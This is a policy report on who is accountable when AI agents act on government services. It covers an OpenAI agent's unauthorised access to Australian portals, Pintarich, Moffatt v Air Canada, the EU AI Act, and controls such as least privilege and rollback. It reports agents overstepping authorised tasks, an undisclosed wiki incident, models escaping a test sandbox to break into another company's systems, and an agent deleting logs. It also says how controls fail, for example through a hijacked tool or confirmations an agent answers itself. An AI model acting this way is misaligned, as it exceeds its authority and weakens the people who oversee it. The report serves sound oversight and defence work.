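OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. That reason looks weak because, after a month, the company still got an important point about credentials wrong. Kwon conceded that it is better to tell people early, even with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed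 data in at least five Australian government websites, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

White writes in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI now reports such incidents immediately and has an "immediate intervention" system for agents found to be capable of unauthorised actions. OpenAI also promised support for the affected agencies, money for cyber defences and an Australian task force. Immediate reporting will be easy to judge when the next incident occurs. The intervention system is harder to assess from outside, because it matters most in cases that OpenAI would otherwise have missed, as it missed this one for weeks.

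### Why the agency's own AI assurance would not have covered it

Services Australia had not bought, built or deployed the agent, so it had nothing to approve. Its AI assurance covers the AI it uses itself. Services Australia's *How we use Artificial Intelligence* describes tools that check whether an uploaded document has missing pages, sort scanned images and find themes in survey responses. Assessing all of these tools thoroughly would not have made the portal any less exposed.

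Two of the five assumptions failed for the agent itself. It was given a research task but went far beyond what anyone had authorised, and no person checked its decisions before they took effect. The assumption of one responsible body held up better than in most agent cases because only OpenAI had built and run the agent, but Services Australia didn't know that until OpenAI wrote to it. Agency frameworks also depend on a more basic assumption than these five, that the agency knows which AI systems can affect its services.

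One could reasonably argue that this was a cyber security failure and that AI assurance should not cover it. A portal has to keep out intruders whether they are people or AI agents, and Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated". Security rules did apply, but an audit from before the breach, *Management of cyber security incidents*, had found Services Australia poorly placed to keep its services running or recover them after a significant incident. That finding doesn't explain why nobody at the agency noticed the agent, because it concerns recovery rather than detection. Still, it gives little reason to think that security rules alone were enough.

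The objection is mostly right about prevention but less convincing about recognising what had happened. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles the country's cyber intelligence, advises organisations to make a named executive accountable for the risks from malicious actors using AI and from the organisation's own use. The OpenAI agent fits neither category, because nobody meant any harm and the agency wasn't using it.

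The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found a similar gap in the government's incident processes, which work for malicious activity but weren't designed to identify and handle novel incidents like this one. Officials weren't sure how novel the event was, so its wider implications didn't get early attention across government. That may partly explain why the matter took nine days after the email to reach the Prime Minister's office.

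The case also matters for agencies that deploy agents themselves, because they would be in OpenAI's position. Suppose version C is looking for a claimant's missing income record and, when one government site refuses access, tries another, as the OpenAI agent did. An assessment of version C that covers only the agency's own records would miss this, so it should also cover what the agent can reach outside the agency. Limiting the agent's permissions and keeping reliable logs might then stop such an attempt, or at least reveal it the same day.

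The government's response so far consists largely of plans. It told departments to urgently review the security of outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). On 10 November it announced a dedicated AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that don't report incidents quickly or that refuse independent checks of their models. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The recommendations include possible changes to criminal law, and it remains unclear whether the breach was an offence. Albanese called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

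The government expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Until such a law is in force, prompt notice of another breach like this will depend largely on the AI company's promises. It makes sense to require companies to give this notice, because an agency can't assess a model it doesn't know about.

### Agents that the public sends

The Medicare agent reached a government service by accident, but agencies will also have to deal with agents that people send on purpose. A claimant could ask one to collect payslips, fill in a benefit claim and submit it. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for senior leaders, Loosemore (2026) expects this to become common but does not claim to know when. Some agents identify themselves with a digital signature. Others work inside the person's browser or app, so the service may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from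 the person. The service can tell from a valid login that somebody controls the account, but not that a human filled in the form.

An agency has even less chance to assess these agents than Services Australia had with OpenAI's. There could be thousands of them, running on different models with different instructions, and the agency would be unable to detect many of them. They could also make approvals the agency has already given less reliable. Suppose staff tested version A, the claim classifier, on forms filled in by hand by people who left boxes empty when they didn't know the answer. An agent may fill every box with something plausible, so version A would mark the claim as complete even though the start date is a guess. The agency could then no longer rely on the test results to judge how well version A handles the claims it receives.

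The volume of appeals is the more immediate problem. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. If the benefits agency had 1,000 appeals a year at two hours each, the same rise would increase the work from 2,000 hours a year to 10,000. Some of the extra appeals would presumably be justified and come from people who had never managed the paperwork before, so an agency shouldn't treat the whole increase as abuse.

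The Dutch case involved people using an AI service, not agents acting alone. Loosemore makes this distinction and finds no large influx of autonomous agents yet. The online shopping figure is even weaker evidence. Visits to American online shops from generative AI services grew by 4,700% in the year to July 2025, but from a tiny base, and most of these visitors were people researching products. Loosemore is a founding partner of Public Digital, a consultancy that advises governments on digital services, so he has some interest in persuading leaders to prepare.

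Loosemore proposes that when an agent identifies itself, the service should check who runs it, whether the person's permission covers this exact action, and whether that permission has expired. The service would also apply its own limits before anything important happens, whether or not it knows that software is involved. These limits can include a cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the action. For a benefits agency, the obvious candidate is a change of bank account, where the agency could write to the claimant and wait two days before sending money to the new account.

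The limits are more useful because they don't depend on detecting anything. If signed agents face extra checks and unsigned ones pass as ordinary customers, developers have a reason to leave out the signature. An agent with access to the claimant's phone and email might also be able to answer a confirmation message itself, so the agency would need a channel that the agent can't use. That channel could become another obstacle for claimants who rely on an agent because they find forms difficult.

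Much of the practical experience comes from payments, where a bank can cap the amount and often reverse a mistake. Loosemore admits not knowing whether the approach will work for benefits, health or housing. The harm from a false statement on a claim form is harder to cap than the amount of a purchase, and whether the claimant or the software made the statement is partly a legal question.

### What a few cases can show

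These cases show that outside agents are a real risk to government portals and that a large consultancy's checks can miss invented sources. We can't use them to estimate how often these gaps cause problems, because there is no count of the chatbots, reports and agents that caused no trouble.

The Medicare case comes closest to having such a count. Treating the 100 organisations that OpenAI notified as 100 incidents in two billion runs would give a nearly worthless estimate of one incident in 20 million runs. OpenAI counted organisations, not incidents, and was still searching its records, and many of the runs may have had no way of reaching an outside website. An agency would also need to know how often any outside agent gets into a system like its own, and no single company's records cover that.

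The sample is also skewed toward failures that the public can see. In all four cases, outsiders raised the problem: reporters, critics of the police, an academic and OpenAI. Anyone could question the New York chatbot or look up Deloitte's references. Failures that leave no public trace are much less likely to become known. If version C enters the wrong start date, the claimant gets a slightly smaller payment and may never learn that an agent was involved. The lack of well-known cases of an agency's own agent damaging its records is therefore weak evidence that such agents are working well.

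Companies can also keep incidents quiet. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. Fortune notes that no American law required it to. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when, so the public may not learn of an incident even when the law requires companies to report it. Australia's planned reporting duty would apply to the companies that build the most advanced models. It would probably bring more breaches like the Medicare one to light, but an agency's own agent could still misread claims for months without anyone outside the agency knowing, and the agency itself might not know.

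## Who answers for harm when an AI system acts for government

Suppose version C, the claims agent, asks a claimant for a missing payslip and gets no reply because the claimant is in hospital. After three weeks, the agent closes the claim and stops a $900 housing payment. The rent goes unpaid, and the bank charges $40 for a failed transfer. The question "Who is responsible?" could mean any of four things.

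Who caused the harm is a question of fact, and several people may have contributed. Legal liability means a court or statute can require someone to pay or put things right. Being answerable to the public means having to explain to the claimant, an ombudsman or parliament what happened. An officer who signs the approval also accepts the residual risk.

Each of these can fall on someone different. An engineer at the supplier may have caused the error, while the agency owes the money, the minister answers questions about it, and an official who has since moved on, rather than the claimant, accepted the risk. Harm can also occur without anyone being liable for all of it. In Australia and England, an unlawful decision doesn't by itself entitle a person to damages. A court usually just sets the decision aside, and the agency has to decide again. The claimant would probably get the $900 back but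 might have to ask for the $40 under a discretionary compensation scheme.

### The parties behind version C

At least six parties influence what version C does, although one company may fill several of these roles.

| Party | What it controls | What evidence it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training, new releases, retirement of old ones | Training records, its own test results, release notes |
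| Platform | Hosting, default settings, which model release answers a request | Logs of each call to the model, the date of any switch |
| Integrator, the firm that assembles the agent | Standing instructions, tools, connections to the agency's records | Configuration history, results of tests on the whole system |
| Agency | Purpose, permissions, data, whether to use the agent at all | Claim files, the signed approval, complaints and appeals |
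| Named owner | Pausing the agent, reporting problems, sometimes its permissions | Whatever reports and logs the others pass on |
| Reviewer | Approving or refusing a particular action | What appeared on the screen at the time |

The named owner and the reviewer are closest to the claimant but hold the least evidence. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output when the important event happened earlier, in a tool call or another company's service. That company may also control the log. The paper reports the views of 30 experts at a three-day workshop, so it doesn't measure how often this happens, but an agency can check its own contracts for the problem.

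The claimant also holds evidence. In this case, the hospital's discharge letter is the best proof that closing the claim was wrong, and none of the companies' logs would contain it.

Jenkins and colleagues describe a conflict between tracing errors and protecting privacy, since a log detailed enough to establish who was at fault may contain someone's medical history. The Government of Canada tells departments to log the type of information an agent passes to a tool, but to log the actual values only when oversight, security or programme integrity requires it. For version C, a log without values might show that the agent changed an end date but not which date it entered. A benefits agency should therefore probably treat the values as necessary for oversight and restrict who can read them.

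### When an agent's output counts as a decision

Statutes usually give an official, such as the head of an agency, the power to grant or stop a benefit, and that official can delegate the power to other officials. Software doesn't hold an office, so an official can use it as a tool but can't ordinarily appoint it as a delegate. It is therefore unclear how the law should treat a letter or a stopped payment that no official decided on.

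In an Australian tax case, Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.157 million, including about $335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. In December 2014 an officer typed some details into a template for bulk letters and sent the result without reading it. According to the letter, the office would accept $839,115.43, including interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money and paid on time. The office later refused to cancel nearly all of the interest, and Pintarich argued that it had already decided the matter and couldn't decide it again.

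In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. Pintarich still lost, two to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority. The first judge had found that the letter didn't purport to communicate a decision on the interest, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018). The majority rejected that reading but agreed with the first judge that Pintarich would lose even if his own reading was right. In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

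Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that an agency shouldn't be able to disown something it has sent out in the form of a decision just because its officer meant something else. Kerr thought it mattered most whether the officer was following the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. "The legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static," Kerr wrote, because technology has changed how agencies decide. The majority conceded that the outcome might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted they would be, and that doubt looks justified now that language models draft letters.

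A clerk who sends one of version B's letters without reading it is in a similar position to the tax officer. If the letter wrongly tells a claimant that the agency has written off an overpayment, the agency could argue that nobody decided to do so. With version C, there may be no official who reached a conclusion about the claim. Under the majority's test, stopping the payment might then not be a decision. That could help the claimant, who could argue that the claim is still open, but it could also make an appeal harder if only decisions can be appealed.

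*Pintarich* doesn't settle these questions. It concerned one power in tax law, and the majority accepted that its description of a decision might not suit every issue. Australia usually deals with the problem through statutes that expressly let a computer decide, and the case didn't concern one of those.

### How legislators authorise machine decisions

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australian federal laws, advises agencies that a system making decisions under legislation needs express authority in that legislation. Under the office's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), the provision must also nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. The law typically treats the computer's decision as that person's own. The note also allows the nominee to be an agency with its own legal personality, although such an agency is not a natural person.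 Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, count 46 provisions in federal Acts by 2024 that let a computer make decisions. They criticise parliament for adding these provisions piecemeal, often without safeguards.

On 19 August 2026, Australia's Parliament amended the law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for Australians with disability (NDIS Commission, *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*, 2026). The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the chief executive of the agency running the scheme may arrange in writing for computer programs to take specified actions. The law treats each action as the chief executive's own "for all purposes", and the chief executive can't delegate the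 power to make these arrangements. A person keeps whatever right of review they would have had against a human decision.

The law also covers decisions that involve discretion or judgement. For these, the chief executive must first publish a decision tree. The tree sets out objective circumstances in which the answer is always yes and others in which it is always no, and any other case goes to a person. In the department's example, a program approves a routine claim for equipment that is below a cost threshold, on an approved list and consistent with the person's plan.

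The decision tree in effect restores two of the five assumptions, because it fixes the purpose and bounds the output. An agent built on a language model could not easily meet that standard alone, since it may answer the same case differently on a second run. Version C could still read the documents and extract the facts, and ordinary software could then apply the tree. The extracted facts could be wrong, so the agency would have to test the extraction separately.

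Brennan and colleagues object to automating discretion unless it clearly benefits the person affected, and they know of no earlier Australian law that expressly allows it. They argue that discretion exists to deal with unusual circumstances, and that fixed rules treat these like ordinary ones. Sending cases that don't fit the decision tree to a person only partly answers this objection, because a case can fit the tree and still be unusual in a way that its drafters didn't foresee. For example, a rule that closes any claim after three weeks' silence would also close the claim of someone who couldn't reply because they were in hospital, unless the drafters had included an exception.

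They also criticised the bill as introduced because only the chief executive could replace a computer's wrong decision with a correct one. If version C worked under such a rule and mishandled 400 claims a year, correcting each in 20 minutes would take the chief executive about 133 hours. The department replies that this power is in addition to ordinary review, and that a correction can take effect from the date of the original error. That would restore the $900, but someone who needs it for this week's rent would still face the delay.

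A program needs no special legal authority if it only assists an official, for instance by doing calculations, recommending an outcome or sending a notice. Version A, the classifier, and version B would therefore usually not need it. Version C could probably request payslips without it but not stop payments. If a clerk had to approve each stop, version C might still count as assisting, but the agency would have a weak argument that an official decided if the clerk approved everything without reading it.

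Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a consultation that closed in January 2025. In July 2026 the government made the Attorney-General responsible for developing a framework, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill on 7 September, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

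Some disclosure duties start sooner. The NDIS agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, under an amendment described in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). From 10 December 2026, privacy policies may also have to explain how personal information is used in automated decisions, even where a person makes the final decision, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. The Australian information commissioner's office looked at the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

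Germany's general law is stricter. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automatic decisions only where a legal provision permits them and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. The rule for social benefits, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, is looser. It allows automation when nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it, but the authority must take account of relevant facts that the person has reported and the automatic process would miss. That duty would help the claimant in hospital only if someone, such as a relative, had written to the agency.

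### Responsibility for what a chatbot tells people

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days, but the airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission".

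In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

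The reasoning would weaken an agency's defence if it blamed version B for a wrong letter or relied on a warning like the one on New York's chatbot. But this is a private-law ruling about a customer and a company, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. An airline can honour a fare it didn't intend to offer, but an agency generally can't pay a benefit that the statute doesn't allow, even if its letter promised one. This is because courts are reluctant to let an official's mistake extend powers that parliament limited.

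During Pintarich's appeal, the court asked whether he wanted to argue contract or estoppel, the rule that can hold people to statements that others have relied on. His lawyers applied to add both arguments, but the court refused because it was too late to raise them, so nobody knows whether they would have succeeded. A person misled by version B would have a better chance of recovering a specific loss, such as the cost of travelling to a pointless appointment, than of receiving the benefit itself.

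### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives most of the duties for a high-risk system to its provider, who designs, tests and documents it, makes human oversight possible and carries out the conformity assessment. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using most kinds of high-risk system. These duties, like the Act's other high-risk rules, don't apply yet.

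Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards, or changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk. The benefits agency could do the last of these by evaluating eligibility with a general assistant sold for office work. An agency that has version C built to order and puts it into service under its own name is the provider from the start.

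The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but normally still has to cooperate and supply the necessary information. It doesn't have to hand over the system's documentation, though, if it clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the supplier's terms could therefore leave an agency having to document a model it can't inspect.

This division suits version A, where one company trains and sells the classifier. For agents, Jenkins and colleagues argue that the law already contains plenty of duties but assigns them to roles that don't neatly match a chain of models, tools and memory from different companies. They propose research into how to identify who controls each part, what evidence would show that party's contribution to an incident, and when a duty passes from one party to another, but they don't offer a working method.

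The Act's roles also don't settle who compensates the claimant. A regulator can enforce a provider's duties, and each member state decides how far public authorities can be fined, but a person who has lost money must usually claim under other law.

### The rule that a named person remains accountable

Canadian and Australian guidance both make a named person accountable for what an AI agent does. According to the Government of Canada, accountability ultimately rests with the agent's designated owner, even when the agent acts by itself within its approved permissions. The Australian Government requires agencies to make a person accountable for decisions that result from agentic AI. It suggests that agencies do the same for systems of many agents and define accountability where outside systems supply data.

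The rule helps claimants, because each of the six parties behind version C can truthfully point to another, and a claimant shouldn't have to work out which company hosts the model. A named owner also has a reason to ask difficult questions before approval. And someone has to be able to stop the agent at short notice. Canada's guidance provides for a delegate when the owner is away, and for pausing, reassigning or deactivating the agent when the owner leaves, unless somebody else formally takes it over. Without that last provision, an agent could easily go on processing claims for months after the only person who understood it had changed jobs.

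The main reason for caution is that people who supervise automated systems can take the blame for failures they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, compares these people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When the nearest human operator takes the blame, the technology's reputation is protected. Elish's cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

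The legal response to the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by a self-driving Uber car in 2018, partly fits this description. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The operator bore some of the blame, having been looking at a phone, according to investigators. But Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching a car drive itself for hours, and it was foreseeable that an operator's attention would lapse.

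iTnews describes an Australian government tool that decides how much aged care funding people qualify for, using information collected by human assessors. Some people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened were given less support, and the assessors couldn't override the tool. An assessor in that position has to face the family's anger about a result they couldn't change. The Senate has passed a bill to make such tools support professional judgement instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported in July.

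Whether the objection applies to version C depends on who the owner is. The NDIS law names the chief executive, who controls budgets and contracts and can refuse to use a system. An agency following the Canadian or Australian guidance could name a team leader who can't refuse a supplier's update, has never seen the platform's logs and needs permission to pause the service. Both choices satisfy the rule, but only the chief executive has anything like the control the rule assumes.

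Jenkins and colleagues say that the person responsible for oversight needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating problems and putting them right. An agency could check these before naming an owner by asking the candidate to pause the agent in a rehearsal and explain one of its past actions from the logs. Someone who can't do either may still be a good contact for claimants, but it would be unfair to discipline them for what the agent does.

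So the rule works for deciding who must explain what happened, provided the owner is senior enough, but it is a poor way to decide who was at fault and doesn't establish who should pay.

### Shared duties, contracts, strict liability and insurance

One alternative is to give each party duties that match what it controls. The provider would give notice of updates, the integrator would record changes to the instructions, and the agency would review permissions. This is fairer than blaming the owner for everything, but sharing duties can let each party assume that another is checking. The arrangement works best when only one party holds each duty and the agency remains the claimant's only point of contact.

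Contract terms can create many of these duties without waiting for legislation. The agency could require 30 days' notice of a new model, access to logs within two days of an incident, and an indemnity, which is a promise to cover specified losses. But the agency may have limited bargaining power, and large suppliers commonly cap what they will pay. A contract also only moves the loss between the parties who signed it, which don't include the claimant.

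Strict liability would make someone pay for harm without proof of fault. This is attractive here because the claimant can't realistically show which of six parties was careless. The EU has moved partly in this direction. Jenkins and colleagues note that its revised Product Liability Directive confirms that software can be a product under no-fault liability. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and can hold a manufacturer liable for defects caused by its own updates. But it compensates people only for injury, damage to property and loss of private data, so purely financial losses like the claimant's missing rent and bank charge would usually fall outside it.

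A government could instead make its own agencies strictly liable for financial losses that their AI agents cause. If version C mishandled 400 claims a year, at an average extra cost of $150 each, the agency would owe $60,000 a year on top of the benefits it owed anyway. That seems affordable, and strict liability would give the agency a reason to reduce the error rate and to recover money from suppliers at fault. It could also discourage agencies from using AI agents that make fewer errors than clerks. Applying the same rule to clerks' mistakes would avoid that but cost more.

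Insurance would spread such losses but do little to explain the harm or establish who was to blame. Insurers also need reliable data on how often agents fail and how much those failures cost, which nobody has. Governments often cover their own losses. The Australian Government, for instance, insures its agencies through its own fund, so the public pays unless the agency can recover the money from a supplier.

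### One stopped payment, two causes

In the example of the claimant in hospital, suppose first that a supplier's update was the cause. The agency had lawfully authorised version C to close claims that people withdraw, and its tests showed that the agent passed unanswered requests to a clerk. The provider then released a new version of the model that treats three weeks of silence as a withdrawal, and the platform switched to it overnight.

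The update triggered the error, though the integrator may have contributed by never defining "withdraw", and the agency by not retesting. Somebody would have to run the same claims through both versions to establish this, which is possible only if the old one is still available. The platform's log would show the date of the switch. The agency would owe the claimant the $900 whatever the investigation found, because it used the agent to exercise its own powers. Whether it could recover any money from a supplier would depend on the contract, and a clause allowing updates without notice would weaken its case considerably.

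The officer who signed had accepted the error rate of the version the agency tested. If the approval papers listed the risk that the model could change without notice, the officer had arguably accepted that too. Otherwise, nobody had knowingly accepted it. The named owner would still have to explain the error, but blaming an owner who had no notice of the update and no power to refuse it would be a clear case of Elish's crumple zone. It would be different if the owner had ignored a notice.

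Now suppose the model never changed. The agency approved version C only to request documents and record the replies, but its technical staff gave the agent a copy of a clerk's account that could also stop payments. The agent misread the silence in the same way. With narrower permissions, its mistake would have left only a wrong note on the file.

This time most of the evidence is inside the agency, in the approval and the record of who set up the account. The suppliers have little to answer for unless the integrator asked for the wider access. The stop is also legally weaker because no official decided to make it, and even under a law like the one for the NDIS, a program's action counts as the chief executive's only if a written arrangement covers it. In the EU, others might also argue that the agency had turned an administrative tool into a high-risk one and so taken on a provider's duties,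 though it is uncertain whether an accidental permission counts as changing the tool's purpose.

The Canadian rule is hard to apply here because it refers to an agent acting within "approved permissions". The software permitted version C to stop payments, but no officer had approved that. The owner should still have to explain the error. Whether the owner was at fault depends on whether they could see the account's permissions and had the authority to reduce them. The person who copied the account should also have to explain their actions.

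The claimant has lost the same $940 either way and can't tell the two causes apart, so the agency should pay first and investigate afterwards. It still needs to know the cause to find the other people affected. If an update caused the loss, the agency would search for every claim closed for lack of a reply since the switch. If a permissions error caused it, the agency would have to check everything the agent did with that account since the account was created.

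## Controls that governments have written for AI agents

Version C, the claims agent, could stop a housing payment because technical staff had given it a copy of a clerk's account. Government guidance for agents written since late 2025 is largely about preventing this kind of mistake. An agency can't predict everything an agent will do, but it can limit what the agent is able to do and check that the limit works.

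It would take hundreds of thousands of error-free trials to show that version C almost never wrongly stops a benefit. Showing that its account can't stop benefits at all takes far less evidence, because someone can log in with that account and try. The result holds until somebody changes the account's permissions, even if the provider changes the model.

The Government of Canada sets out two principles for AI agents. Bounded autonomy means tight, explicit limits on an agent's data, tools, permissions and scope, which make harm less likely. Recoverability means that staff can pause or stop an agent and quickly return it to a safe state, which makes any harm less severe. Digital NSW's guidance of October 2025 and the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contain much the same controls. Six cyber security agencies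 from five countries wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The most recent text is the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, from June 2026.

### Limits on data, tools and permissions

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the data and tools its task needs. The Government of Canada advises departments to make agents read-only by default and to add the power to send, update or publish only for the step that needs it. Departments should also cap how often an agent can act. If version C can change at most 50 payments a day, a fault that staff discover after three days will have affected at most 150 payments.

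In New South Wales, the owner of an agent decides what it may do alone, what needs approval and what only people may do, and locks those limits so that the agent can't change them. Dayos, an automation company, sets similar limits on an IT support agent, according to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. The agent resets passwords by itself. It can diagnose more serious problems but needs a person's approval to fix them, and it can't change anyone's permissions. The benefits agency could let version C record a payslip, require approval for a change of payment and leave stopping a payment to clerks.

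Such a limit has to be in software outside the model, because a model usually, but not always, follows a written instruction such as "never stop a payment". The May 2026 version of Singapore's framework distinguishes structural and rule-based controls from those that depend on a model or a prompt, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Withholding a permission is a structural control, so the agency can verify it directly.

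These limits restrict what the system can do, rather than assuming that its output is limited. Version C can still write almost anything, but it can do only a limited number of things with what it writes. The limits also compensate for a vaguely defined purpose, because an agent without access to payments can't start deciding who gets paid.

These controls fail most easily when permissions are too broad from the start or nobody checks them again. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. The cyber agencies warn against checking permissions only when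 the system starts, because an earlier approval may no longer be appropriate.

A limit on an agent can also fail through a connected system, as in the Canadian example of the agent that closed tickets, which the Government of Canada invented to show good practice. Even when the department does everything right, and the agent can only draft replies and cannot change a ticket's status, its replies still trigger closures during a busy period. The department recovers because it gets an alert and staff reopen the tickets.

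### Harm within the limits

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. In another of the cyber agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has write access to the whole file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

Version C's job includes entering start dates, so restricting its permissions can't prevent it from entering a wrong one. Ordinary software could catch a few errors by rejecting start dates in the future or sending any change of more than $200 a month to a clerk. A plausible but wrong date would still get through.

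Combinations of permissions are harder to review than single permissions. Suppose version C may read medical evidence and may also email employers to ask for payslips. Each permission is reasonable by itself, but together they allow version C to tell an employer about a claimant's illness. With six tools there are 36 ordered pairs, which staff could review in a day or two, and 216 sequences of three. There are far too many ten-step sequences for anyone to review.

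The agency can instead follow the data. IMDA recommends taint tracing, or mapping all of an agent's workflows to see how untrusted data could move through them. The method is meant to guard against attacks, but the same map would show every route from medical evidence to a tool that sends information out. The agency could then limit version C to a fixed template when it emails employers. Or it could use two agents, one that reads the evidence and one that writes to employers and sees only that the March payslip is missing. The cyber agencies also recommend separating agents by function. But the agency would then have a team of agents, and Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents in teams often leave problems to one another.

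The limits themselves may not hold against a very capable model. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's models were given a hacking benchmark to solve. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software OpenAI hosted, used it to escape the test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to get the solution. OpenAI had deliberately left its usual safeguards off and had set the models a hacking task, so the test was very different from an agent processing claims, but it is still a reason to treat a closed environment as a control that can fail.

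So the argument for assuring the limits holds for actions that version C can't take, as long as the software enforcing the limits works. For everything version C can do, the agency still depends on testing, monitoring and repair, although the limits make the worst case less harmful. The agency will have to leave more to these methods if it wants a more useful agent, because the agent will need to be allowed to do more.

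The cyber agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Version C's work is neither, because it reads medical evidence and changes people's income. The Australian Government's addendum is more permissive and expects agencies to have a way for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. An Australian agency could therefore follow the addendum and still go against the advice of its own government's cyber experts.

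### Reversible actions and tested rollback

A clerk's approval can stop an agent's mistake before it does harm, but an agent may work faster than anyone can read, so it is also useful to be able to undo its actions afterwards. The Government of Canada recommends version histories and undo options, with previews and approvals where a full undo is impossible. It also wants legal reviews to identify uses where an agent would be inappropriate because its actions couldn't be undone.

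"Rollback" can mean restoring the agent or restoring the records. Returning the agent to an earlier version prevents new mistakes but leaves the old ones in place. Restoring the records from a backup removes correct work along with the mistakes. At 40,000 claims a year, version C handles about 160 each working day. If staff discover after five days that a fault has caused errors in 5% of its claims, a full restore would undo the work on 760 correct claims to fix 40. It would be better to reverse only the 40, but the agency would need a log that identifies them.

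Digital NSW advises agencies to check that manual takeover and rollback work in a realistic environment before an agent goes into production. This is one of the more valuable items in its guidance, because undoing a change in one system may not undo its effects in another. If version C changes a bank account number and a payment goes out overnight, restoring the old number won't recover the money.

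The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recounts a case that ABC News reported in August. Someone's AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it. The customer who lost the place had nothing to do with the task and might never have known an agent was involved.

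Reversal also depends on somebody noticing the mistake in the first place.

### Logs, identities and registers

Canadian guidance calls for keeping a full log of an agent's actions in a system the agent can't change. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends keeping agents in an environment where they can't write to logs, so other software has to record what they do. Otherwise, an agent like the one that installed patches could delete the evidence of its mistake.

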